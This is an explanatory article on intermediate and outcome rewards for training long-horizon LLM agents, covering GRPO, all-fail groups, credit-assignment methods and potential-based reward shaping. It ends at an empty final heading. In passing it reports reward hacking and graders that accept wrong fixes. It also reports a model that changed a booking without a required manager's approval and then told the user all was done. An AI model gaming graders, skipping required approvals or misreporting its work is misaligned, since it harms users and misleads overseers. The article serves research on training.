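# Intermediate rewards for training AI agents on long tasks

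## Why long tasks give a learning agent so little feedback

Intermediate rewards are scores that an AI agent receives during training for partial progress on a task, whether or not it finishes. An agent here is a language model that acts over many turns. It runs code, calls tools or clicks through a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. On a long task, the model usually receives one score at the end that records only success or failure, and intermediate rewards are meant to give it more information.

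### The training loop

For a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training material. In the training loop they describe, an environment determines which actions the agent can take and what those actions do. The environment might be a code repository with a terminal or a clone of a spreadsheet program. A task instance sets one job inside the environment, with its own starting state and grader. The agent then makes a complete attempt, called a rollout. Each step of the rollout is one model output and the observation that follows it. When the rollout ends, a verifier (a program or model that checks the finished work) returns the outcome reward, usually 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more probable, and the loop repeats.

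A data-warehouse repair job makes a convenient running example. It simplifies a training environment that Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, describe. A retailer has six months of sales records in damaged files, with duplicates, gaps and column names that change from month to month. The agent must turn them into a clean database and two summary files, in five stages:

1. Inspect the source files and find out what is wrong with them.
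2. Clean and reconcile the customer, product and transaction records.
3. Load the sales into the database's central table.
4. Compute totals from that table and check them.
5. Write the summary files.

Each stage depends on the one before. If the agent misses a duplicate transaction in stage 2, a total in stage 4 will be wrong even if its arithmetic there is correct. The verifier checks the finished database and the summaries, and returns 1 only if everything is right.

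A bare 1 or 0 does not tell the algorithm how hard to push. For that it needs a baseline, some idea of the score to expect on this task. Older methods train a second network to predict it. Zhihong Shao and colleagues proposed a cheaper way in *DeepSeekMath* (2024): let the model attempt the same task several times and use the average reward as the baseline. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, is the reference point for most of the work on training agents discussed here. For a group of G rollouts with rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, rollout i receives the advantage

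Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and the size sets the strength of the push.

Suppose the agent attempts the warehouse repair eight times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. If four had succeeded, each success would have gotten +1 and each failure −1. A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced, which is sensible, but the update depends entirely on the difference between rollouts that did well and those that did badly.

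### When every attempt fails

Now suppose that all eight attempts fail, which researchers call an all-fail group. Every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0, and the rewards give the agent nothing to learn from. The advantages are also 0 when all eight attempts succeed, but this matters less because the agent can already do the task.

If an agent solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that all G attempts in a group fail is (1 − p)^G. Hu and colleagues calculate that for groups of eight, this chance is 66% at p = 0.05 and 92% at p = 0.01. Doubling the group to sixteen still leaves a 44% chance at p = 0.05. At p = 0.01, the trainer would need 69 rollouts of a single task to have an even chance of seeing at least one success. One model in *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averaged 83.7 turns per attempt on software-repair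 tasks, and at that length 69 rollouts would take nearly 5,800 turns.

Such all-fail groups can be common early in training. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a small model's first training iteration, 9 of 16 groups failed entirely on simulated household chores and 14 of 16 on simulated web shopping.

If anything, the formula underestimates how often a whole group fails, because it uses the same p for every task. Real collections mix easy tasks with hopeless ones. Suppose an agent has a 50% success rate on one task in ten and never succeeds on the rest. Its average success rate is still 5%, but about 90% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success, instead of 66%. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, found this effect in a training run on school mathematics problems.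 Of 800 logged groups of four attempts, 54.75% contained no correct answer. A uniform success rate of 25%, roughly the model's accuracy before training, would have predicted 32%.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. This suggests that the lost groups hurt the finished model, but it doesn't prove it. A weak model fails more groups and also scores lower, so the correlation would appear even if the lost groups did no harm.

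GRPO's choice of baseline causes part of the problem. Nie and colleagues replaced the group average with a fixed reference, so that a correct answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1. With groups of four, their model then solved 73.8% of the test problems, against 28.4% with the group average. With groups of eight, the gap narrowed to 85.8% against 81.7%. The lack of signal therefore comes from the algorithm as well as the reward. But these tests used single answers to mathematics questions, and the fix works less well for the warehouse task. When every rollout in a group fails, each gets −1, so the update pushes the agent away from an attempt that got through four stages as strongly as from one that never opened a file.

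Trainers can also simply avoid tasks that are too hard. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3% on any task they train on, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a 2% success rate, a group of 64 rollouts has no successes about 27% of the time, which a well-funded laboratory may find tolerable. One interviewee suggested mixing in some tasks that the agent cannot yet do, since training on the others may bring them within reach. This addresses the problem, but it requires tasks at every intermediate level of difficulty.

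A single rollout shows what is lost when every attempt in a group fails. Hou and colleagues describe an agent's attempt to fix a bug that made Dask, a Python library for parallel computing, crash when writing an empty array to disk. The agent reproduced the crash, inspected the right code and made a change that fixed the reported example. Its version passed all 471 existing tests that the verifier ran and one of the two tests written for the bug. It failed the other test and received zero reward, as did the other attempts in its group.

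The same researchers then tested whether failed attempts could be rescued. They had a much larger model pick a point in a failed attempt and write a short continuation before the original agent took over again. In 30.7% of these interventions, at least one resulting attempt passed the verifier. Some of that success is due to the larger model's help, but the figure suggests that a fair number of failed attempts go wrong at a single point and are still recoverable until then.

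### When one score covers every step

The other shortfall appears even when some attempts succeed. GRPO computes one advantage per rollout and applies it to every token the model wrote, in every turn. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a reward on the final output alone must lead to this uniform credit. In the warehouse example, the successful rollout might include both a clever check that caught the duplicate records and a dozen turns spent rereading files, and both would get +2.65. A failed rollout that did the first four stages perfectly and then misspelled a field name in a summary file gets −0.38 for everything, including those four stages.

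Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps were responsible for the result. As early as 1961, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

An agent can still learn when every step in a rollout gets the same credit. Useless rereading will turn up in failed rollouts about as often as in successful ones, so over enough attempts the updates for and against it roughly cancel. The clever check turns up more often in successful rollouts, so it is reinforced overall. This takes many rollouts, because each step's own contribution has to be separated from the noise of all the others. Spreading the final reward backwards over the steps with a discount for distance doesn't solve the problem, at least when every attempt has failed. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit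 Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that the discounted reward is then still zero at every step.

All-fail groups and uniform credit need different fixes, so a scheme may solve one problem without solving the other. For an all-fail group, it is enough to rank the failed attempts, and a single partial score for each finished rollout would do that. Fixing uniform credit requires judging individual steps, or at least stretches of a rollout.

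### What happens as the horizon grows

Horizon is the length of a task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines it as the number of sequential decisions or actions the task requires, while other authors measure it in working time, usually the hours a skilled person would need. A simple example, with horizon counted in steps, illustrates its effect on both shortfalls. Suppose a task consists of dependent steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. Suppose also that errors at different steps are independent and that the agent carries on to the end after a mistake. The chance of success over H steps is then 0.95^H.

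| Dependent steps, all sharing one score | Chance that a rollout succeeds | Groups of eight with no success | Correct steps in an average failed rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | under 0.01% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.07% | 8.8 |
| 20 | 36% | 2.9% | 18.4 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 53% | 47.3 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% | 95.0 |

All-fail groups are negligible for tasks of up to about 20 steps, then quickly become the majority as tasks get longer. The credit problem is already present at five steps, where the average failed rollout contains nearly four correct steps, and it grows steadily with task length. Whenever a failed rollout shares a group with a success, the update discourages all of its correct steps along with the one or two that caused the failure.

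A better agent raises the threshold but doesn't remove it. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, only 2.6% of groups fail outright at 100 steps, but at 500 steps the share is back to 95%. Developers tend to give more capable agents longer tasks, which is one reason people still argue over intermediate rewards despite rapid progress in the models.

The independence assumption is strong and can make the table's percentages too low or too high. Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the table implies. They also build on their mistakes, as with the duplicate transaction, so one error causes others. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the trend agrees with the wider literature. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents and found that, in both training and evaluation, a single final score becomes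 less informative as tasks lengthen, and researchers respond by scoring individual steps. Their conclusion comes from reading other people's work, which one person classified largely by rule, and not from measuring the effect directly.

### Longer tasks, and more of them

Scaling up agent training can mean using longer tasks, with more dependent steps or more hours of work before the verifier returns a result. It can also mean using more tasks of more types, so that the agent learns to repair warehouses as well as file expense reports, trace network faults and reproduce research results.

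Training collections with longer tasks tend to have fewer of them. Hu and colleagues timed one strong model on several collections. Its median attempt took two minutes on SWE-Smith, which has about 50,000 software tasks, and 12.4 minutes on their own collection, which has 1,170. Barber and Denain found demand for both longer tasks and more tasks, and their interviewees said the main bottleneck was adding tasks without losing quality.

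Longer tasks worsen both shortfalls, which strengthens the case for scoring partial progress, but a larger number of tasks makes that scoring more work, because somebody or something has to decide what counts as progress in each one. An expert could write excellent partial scores for the warehouse repair in an afternoon and still have thousands of other tasks to score.

Researchers disagree about what to do. Some think rewarding the final outcome is enough, provided that trainers choose tasks of suitable difficulty and use enough computing power. Others write milestones by hand. These are checkable states that a successful attempt passes through, such as "the central table is complete". When a program generates the task, it can also compute the correct state after each stage and score the agent against it. Another approach is to train a separate model, called a process reward model, to score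 individual steps. The last approach skips that training and asks a general-purpose model at each step whether the agent is making progress.

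## The view that the final outcome is reward enough

The simplest response to the shortage of feedback is to keep the final score as the only reward and make better use of it. Supporters accept that one score per attempt carries little information, but argue that it measures what the trainer wants, while every partial score relies on someone's guess about what will lead to that outcome. More attempts and better-chosen tasks can make up for how rarely attempts succeed.

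The view gained much of its standing from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a set format. Its paper listed process reward models, which score individual steps, among the methods that had not worked, and gave three reasons. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Third, using a process reward model encourages reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure), and retraining it takes computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek found these models useful for picking the best of several answers, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

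These reasons don't all apply equally to agents. The first mostly doesn't apply, because an agent's work already comes in steps. The second is sometimes weaker too, because a program can check whether a database table has the right rows even when nobody can easily check a line of reasoning. The third still applies to any trained scorer, but it applies less to milestones that a program checks.

### How much more data outcome rewards need

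A common worry is that outcome rewards inherently need far more data than intermediate rewards. Each score applies to a whole attempt, so the trainer seems to need a good sample of whole attempts, and the number of possible attempts grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent that chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps can produce over a million different attempts, but there are only 40 combinations of step and action to learn about.

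Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcome rewards need not cause this explosion. Under standard assumptions about data coverage, it is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, up to a factor that is polynomial in the horizon H, the number of steps. Coverage means, roughly, that the data contain enough of the situations a good agent would meet and the actions it would take. A polynomial factor grows like a fixed power of H, such as H², rather than exponentially, like 2^H.

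The theorem's guarantee is limited. A fixed power of H can still be large, since H² is 10,000 for a task of 100 steps. The theorem also concerns how much data a suitable algorithm needs, and does not show that GRPO is such an algorithm. Jia and colleagues suggest that if outcome rewards do worse in practice, the algorithms are the likely cause.

The coverage assumption matters most for long tasks. The agent in the earlier example, which gets each dependent step right 95% of the time, completes 200 steps without an error in about one attempt in 28,500. Its own attempts therefore contain almost no examples of the late situations that a good agent would meet, so the theorem's condition fails where feedback is scarcest.

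Jia and colleagues also show that when the trainer has a verifier or can let the agent continue from intermediate states, the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward model. An action's advantage is the expected final result after taking it, minus the expected result beforehand. If the warehouse agent succeeds in 40% of attempts continued from a certain state, and in 60% of those continued after it has also removed the duplicate records, then removing them has an advantage of +0.2. On this view, a trainer with enough final results can calculate step scores from them and doesn't need a separate source of judgment.

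### More attempts at each task

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, make a strong practical case for outcome rewards in agent training. They argue that the limits other researchers have reported come from how those researchers ran the training. Earlier work on their main benchmark used groups of eight rollouts or fewer. At a 5% success rate, only 34% of groups of eight contain the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs, compared with 81% of groups of 32. Larger groups also make updates less dependent on a single lucky attempt. At the same success rate, 83% of mixed groups of eight contain exactly one success, which then dominates the update, compared with about 40% of mixed groups of 32.

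This changes how to read reports that very hard tasks damage training, which led some researchers to drop such tasks. Pu and colleagues think the tasks needed more attempts, and they keep them in the pool. Once the agent has mastered the easier tasks, only the hard ones still produce mixed groups.

Their benchmark, AppWorld, has agents operate simulated everyday apps by writing code over dozens of turns. Hidden tests then check the result, so the share of tests passed could serve as a partial score. Pu and colleagues instead reward only attempts that pass every test, because an agent can pass some tests while following an approach that can't succeed. In the warehouse task, an agent that loads the sales before removing duplicates might pass every check on the table's structure. A partial reward could then reinforce that order.

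They also try to keep the agent's behavior from narrowing as it trains repeatedly on the same small pool of tasks. They penalize drift from the original model, use each batch of rollouts for only one update, and weight all the agent's tokens equally so that long attempts count in full.

With this recipe, a 14-billion-parameter open model gained more than 50 percentage points on AppWorld. It completed 86.9% of the normal test tasks and 67.6% of the harder set, ranking first on the public leaderboard in February 2026. The same design principles raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score by 16.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The AppWorld ranking is weak evidence that outcome rewards beat the alternatives, because the leaderboard entries use different models, software and sampling rules. Pu and colleagues also gave their agent a larger interaction budget at test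 time. But the gain over the starting model shows that outcome rewards can work on tasks of dozens of turns.

Larger groups become impractical if tasks get longer and the agent doesn't get more reliable. Pu and colleagues suggest choosing the group size from the success rate p on the hardest tasks. To see at least one success with probability τ, the trainer needs about ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p) rollouts. For an agent that gets 95% of dependent steps right, an 80% chance of a success takes 21 rollouts at 50 steps, about 270 at 100 steps and about 46,000 at 200 steps. An agent that gets 99% of steps right needs only 12 rollouts at 200 steps. The case for outcome rewards therefore depends on training the agent to be reliable on shorter or easier tasks before giving it the longest ones.

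### Choosing tasks that the agent sometimes solves

The standard way to deal with all-fail groups is to select tasks by success rate. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave different minimums: one success in 128 rollouts, which is below 1%, or a rate of 2–3%. The lowest usable rate therefore depends partly on how many rollouts a trainer can run. One interviewee also suggested an upper limit, discarding a task once the agent solves it about 70% of the time and moving on to harder ones. If the agent never succeeds, the task may be impossible. A founder of an environment company wanted a person to solve such a task blind before anyone used it for training.

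Microsoft's ThinkingBox is a detailed example of this kind of selection. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe it as a simulated workplace in which an agent talks to a simulated user and changes company records through software tools. Its test set has 507 tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance and two kinds of internal support. When an attempt ends, a program compares the records with what the task required. Each of the m checks returns 0 or 1, and the reward is their product:

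V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

One failed check makes the whole reward 0. The checks also look for unwanted changes, so an agent that issues the right refund but alters another customer's order gets nothing. Some tasks also check the final message to the user. The order of the agent's actions doesn't matter, so any route to the correct records earns the full reward.

In one test task, a traveler wants to swap a suite for a cheaper room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunding the money and telling the traveler that everything was done. After training, it left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts.

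Before training, Li and colleagues had the model attempt each candidate task several times. They estimated its success rate, allowing for the small number of attempts, and placed the task in the most probable of five difficulty bands. "Too hard" covered success rates below 8% and "too easy" those of 90% or more. With eight attempts, a single success is enough to move a task from "too hard" to the next band, "hard", which they kept. For the 27-billion-parameter model's main run, they used only 187 training tasks, all separate from the test set. During that run, they also replaced groups in which every attempt received the same score.

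After 50 training steps, the model's average success rate on the test set had risen from 51.7% to 60.8%, and the number of tasks it solved in all 20 attempts had risen from 38 to 107. This shows that a strict final reward can make an agent more consistent at tasks it could already solve some of the time.

Results from a smaller model suggest that a lot depends on the starting success rate. Li and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model, adjusting only a small set of added weights. Its success rate on retail tasks rose from 19.9% to 41.9%, but it gained only about one point in each of the two support domains, where it started at 1.2% and 2.3%. The selection rule probably left few tasks from those domains in the training pool, so the small gains could be due to sparse rewards, sparse training data, or both.

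Microsoft reported these results on its own system. The test tasks are also fairly short, averaging 4.4 to 8.8 required actions depending on the domain. The results show that the final database state can work as a reward, but not that it would be enough for tasks with hundreds of dependent steps.

### What Arctic-SWE needed besides a final score

Snowflake, a data-software company, tested outcome rewards on longer attempts of up to 100 turns. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with a check borrowed from supervised training, where failure to memorize a small set of examples usually indicates a bug. They chose 160 software-repair tasks that a 4-billion-parameter model had solved at least once in four attempts, and trained on them repeatedly. With a sound training method, the model should eventually solve nearly all of them and keep doing so.

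Two public training recipes failed this check. Both reached a reward of about 70% and would have seemed to work if training had stopped there. But one had collapsed by the 11th pass through the tasks, and the other, according to Snowflake's summary of the work, dropped from 70% to 36% within two updates before recovering.

The first problem was that attempts with malformed tool calls could still earn the reward. The software around an agent often helps it recover from such a call, for instance by returning a hint. If the attempt then succeeds, GRPO reinforces the malformed call along with everything else. Liu and colleagues introduced a gated reward, which required the agent to submit its work explicitly. An attempt ended with zero reward if the agent used an invalid format, repeated a tool call or exhausted its budget. Performance rose steadily to a plateau of 74.5%, but started to collapse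 at the 42nd pass. The gate had checked tool calls only after a lenient parser had repaired some of them. Once Liu and colleagues also checked the model's raw output, performance stopped collapsing and held at around 80%.

The remaining problems were in the computing system. The program that generated attempts and the program that trained the model gave slightly different probabilities for the same text. Some attempts continued from cached calculations made with older weights, and uneven scheduling delayed others until they were too old to use. After fixing these problems, Liu and colleagues reached 95.8% between passes 200 and 230. Runs without the format checks still failed after the fixes, so the training needed both the checks and the fixes.

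This history complicates the idea of a pure outcome reward, because the gate inspects individual turns and can cancel the reward for a correct repair, although it never gives credit for partial progress. But it also supports the case for outcome-only rewards, because an apparent limit of the reward may be a fault in the training software. In Liu and colleagues' simple model of the damage, an agent that learns tasks at rate g and loses them at rate d can't keep the share it has mastered above g / (g + d). An agent that learns nine times as fast as it forgets will level off at 90%, however much data it gets.

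Liu and colleagues then used the full recipe to train the same small model on 3,606 tasks, with the tasks' original tests as the final grader. For this run, they also dropped tasks that the agent always solved or repeatedly failed. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0% after 43,520 rollouts. FrogNano, a competing project built on the same model, reported 61.5% with a budget of 256,000 rollouts and a system that creates new tasks during training.

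A model can get worse at retired tasks without the training score showing it. In a later run, Liu and colleagues counted every retired task as solved. When they retested a sample of them, the 4-billion-parameter model's average reward had fallen from 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks showed almost no decline. Developers who retire mastered tasks should therefore keep retesting them, especially with a small model.

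The final score may also be wrong, which is a more basic problem. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 software tasks that had passed the usual validation, in which the tests must fail before the official fix and pass after it. They had another model write plausible but wrong fixes and ran the tests on them. In 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong fix earned full reward. One issue called for renaming a class from EnumMeta to EnumType, as Python had done. Its tests only checked that the new name could be imported, so a one-line alias that renamed nothing passed all 20.

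To measure the harm, Liu and colleagues trained on 4,889 of these tasks twice, once with the original tests and once with stronger ones. By step 250, the agent trained with stronger tests had fully mastered 29.0% of its training tasks, compared with 40.9% for the other agent. Yet it did better on SWE-bench Verified at every matched checkpoint. At step 200 it scored 59.1%, above the other agent's best score through step 350, 55.5%. Since only the tests differed, this is good evidence that improving the final grader helps a lot, and doing so requires no step scores. It also shows that a trainer can't assume the outcome reward is accurate just because a program computes it, even when agents aren't actively gaming the grader.

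Arctic-SWE is also the company's account of its own work. Most of its comparisons rely on single training runs with one set of agent software, and the team used SWE-bench Verified to choose which checkpoints to report. Like Microsoft's researchers, Liu and colleagues did not train a matching agent with intermediate rewards. The two projects therefore show how well agents can do when trained on a final score alone, but not whether partial scores would have worked better.

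### Calculating step credit from final results

Supporters of outcome rewards also point out that a trainer can avoid giving equal credit to every step by comparing steps across several attempts and using the final results to estimate which steps helped. The reward still comes from the verifier, and the trainer changes only how it is distributed over the steps.

GiGPO identifies steps where different attempts reached the same state. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its formula. Steps with identical observations form a group, and each step's return is the final reward discounted by the number of steps remaining. GiGPO calculates step advantages from these returns in the same way that GRPO calculates advantages from the rewards of whole attempts. It then multiplies each step advantage by a fixed weight and adds it to the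 usual advantage for the whole attempt.

Suppose three attempts at the warehouse repair all reach a screen that lists the damaged files. Attempt A checks for duplicates and succeeds five steps later. Attempt B rereads a file, returns to the screen two steps later, then checks for duplicates and succeeds five steps after returning. Attempt C loads the records immediately and fails. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the four visits to the screen compare as follows.

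| Action taken from the shared screen | Discounted return | Advantage of the whole attempt | GiGPO's step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checks for duplicates | 0.59 | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| B rereads a file | 0.48 | +0.71 | +0.26 |
| B checks for duplicates | 0.59 | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| C loads the records | 0 | −1.41 | −1.70 |

GRPO gives both of B's actions the same credit. GiGPO gives the reread less credit because rereading delayed the success. GiGPO needs no extra attempts or step labels to do this.

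GiGPO works best when states recur exactly, as they often do in simulated homes and web shops. Two agents editing a large code repository will soon be in different states, so their actions can't be compared. Agents can also reach the same screen after doing different things. If one agent had damaged the customer records before it reached the file list, GiGPO would count the damage partly against its next action.

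HCAPO, from Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, needs no repeated states. It asks how much more likely an action becomes once the successful ending is known. In theory, the credit for action a in state s is

Q = (probability of a given s and the final state / probability of a given s) × discounted final reward

An action that is twice as likely in hindsight gets double credit. To estimate the probability in hindsight, Tan and colleagues put the successful ending in the model's prompt and have the model score the action it took earlier. They divide this score by the average hindsight score over the attempt, rather than by the action's probability without hindsight, and limit the ratio to a fixed range. If checking for duplicates scores 0.6 and rereading a file scores 0.3 in an attempt that averages 0.4, their ratios are 1.5 and 0.75.

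This shortcut weakens the link to cause and effect. A routine command may score highly because its wording is easy to predict, whether or not the agent knows the ending. Dividing by the attempt's average doesn't remove that advantage, as dividing by the command's own ordinary probability would. Tan and colleagues nonetheless report large gains over GRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model, from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on the shopping benchmark WebShop.

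TRACE measures progress by how predictable the correct answer has become. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, apply it to agents that search for facts. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model scores the known correct answer given everything the agent has found so far. Let dₖ be the average negative log-probability per token of that answer after k calls, plus a small constant. It is large when the answer seems unlikely, and shrinks as the agent finds evidence. The credit for the next call is

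δₖ = ln(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

This is a temporal-difference method, which scores an action by the change in estimated value from one state to the next. Suppose the gap starts at 4. A redundant search leaves it at 4, opening a useful page cuts it to 2, a second page cuts it to 0.5, and a misleading document raises it to 1. The four credits are 0, +0.69, +1.39 and −0.69. They add up to ln(4/1), or 1.39. This total depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't increase it by adding pointless searches.

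A search may reveal only a link whose value becomes clear when the agent opens it. Tao and colleagues therefore spread credit over a window of several calls. This credits the search too, but loses the exact cancellation. They add this credit to the ordinary outcome advantage. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, their training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2% to 35.6% and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 8.4% to 42.6%. The comparison is with the untrained models, so these gains include any that ordinary outcome training would have produced.

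In Self-Credit, a method developed at Meta (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent periodically summarizes its work and cites the earlier turns that mattered. The trainer then compares citations across attempts. It strengthens the credit for turns cited in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones, and increases the penalty for turns cited repeatedly but only in failed attempts. A turn cited in both kinds of attempt gets no boost. Without this comparison, an agent could collect extra credit by citing everything. On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit beat the strongest competing training method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one.

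*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* introduces GACA, which keeps GiGPO's two kinds of advantage but changes their mix at each step. It puts more weight on the step comparison when the model had given the agent's response a low probability, and more on the result of the whole attempt when the response was routine. On ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 96.9% with this rule and 93.1% with the best fixed mix. Shuffling the weights among the steps cut the score to 88.5%, which suggests that the placement of the credit matters.

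The same experiment also shows how easily a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. With step comparisons switched off, GACA's training setup reached 85.9%, while the published GRPO score for that model was 72.8%. More than half of the apparent 24-point gain over GRPO therefore came from other differences, such as longer training or the choice of checkpoint. Tan and colleagues' GRPO scores are the same as the published ones in GACA's comparison, so the gains they report may contain a similar error. Liu and colleagues make this complaint about the field as a whole, and it is a good reason to trust comparisons within one setup more than those across papers.

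### When every rollout fails

Most of these methods only redistribute an existing signal. When every attempt in a group fails, GiGPO compares returns that are all 0. HCAPO multiplies its hindsight ratio by a final reward of 0 and has no successful ending to put in the prompt. Self-Credit multiplies each turn's weight by an advantage of 0. GACA mixes two advantages that are both 0, apart from a small penalty for invalid actions. That penalty can rank attempts by how valid their actions were, but not by how far they got.

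| Method | What it needs to assign step credit | Credit for progress in an all-fail group |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | States that recur | None |
| HCAPO | A successful ending and an extra scoring pass | None |
| TRACE | A known correct answer in words | Yes |
| Self-Credit | Citations and turns that match across attempts | None |
| GACA | States that recur and the model's own probabilities | None |

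TRACE is the exception because it derives step credit from the answer key instead of comparing final scores. If all eight agents give the wrong answer but one found the right document, TRACE can still reward the search that found it. It therefore uses more information than whether the final answer passed or failed. This method works for a question with a short known answer, such as a date of death, but many agent tasks have no single correct text to score. The warehouse agent could repair its files with many programs, and a model's confidence in one reference program may be a poor measure of an agent's progress in writing another.

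The shortage can be severe before anyone selects tasks. Surge AI, a company that builds training environments, found that with pass-or-fail rewards, a 122-billion-parameter model earned any reward within four attempts on only 16.8% of training tasks, and a 35-billion-parameter model on only 2.4%. When Surge AI instead rewarded each attempt by the fraction of the grader's criteria it met, the larger model's share rose to 82.7%.

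That is a vendor's account of its own product, and the two percentages overstate the improvement. Four attempts that meet the same half of the criteria all earn a reward, but it is the same reward, so GRPO has no difference to learn from. Surge AI's figures also don't include a run in which the trainer kept pass-or-fail rewards and used the same computing power on larger groups or easier tasks. They do show that, with the smaller model, an outcome-only trainer limited to four attempts per task would have to set aside more than 97% of the collection, at least until the agent improved.

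## Milestones written by hand

Trainers can keep hard tasks instead of setting them aside by rewarding the agent for partial progress. The obvious method is to list milestones and give a bonus for reaching each one. Researchers did this long before language models existed, and they learned early that a bonus that seems sensible can lead an agent to learn the wrong behavior.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to their account of the first experiments, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, because it was rewarded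 on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and not penalized on the rest.

Klassen reduces the problem to a short road with a goal at the end. Each move loses the agent 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. A designer who wants faster learning adds 3 points for each move forward. The last column of the table shows a fix that takes back the 3 points whenever the agent moves backward.

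| Move | Original reward | Bonus for advancing | Bonus, with the same penalty for retreating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the simple bonus, an agent can move back and forth indefinitely, earning one point per round trip until it has more than the 100 points it would get at the goal. After the repair, a round trip lowers the agent's total reward by exactly as much as it did originally.

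### A bonus that loops cannot collect

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how far along the task is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward, the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount per step. With γ = 1, meaning no discount, the agent simply receives the change in potential. Over three moves it collects

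[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If the path returns to where it began, the total is zero. With a discount, the same cancellation over T moves leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In the warehouse repair, Φ could be the number of stages completed so far. An agent that deletes the central table loses a point, then regains it by loading the table again. With a plain bonus for loading the table, the agent would earn the bonus again on every reload.

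By the theorem, adding F also leaves the best policy unchanged, where a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The Q-value is the expected final result of taking an action in a given state and then following a given policy. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep their order and the best choice stays the same. Klassen points out that this shift is the same for any policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal too.

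The guarantee requires that the potential depend only on the state, and that the state contain everything that affects what happens next. If γ = 1, every attempt must also eventually end, and the potential must be zero once it has ended. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, can make the agent prefer a worse policy unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

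The designer must still choose Φ. The ideal potential is the best result the agent could expect from each state, because the agent would then need to look only one step ahead to act well. Nobody knows that value in advance, but milestones give a rough estimate. In one test Klassen describes, an agent on a grid had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, five subgoals in all. The potential was −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps the task takes. If t is 40, the potential rises from −36 at the start to −4 after the fourth flag.

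### Why safe shaping cannot rescue an all-fail group

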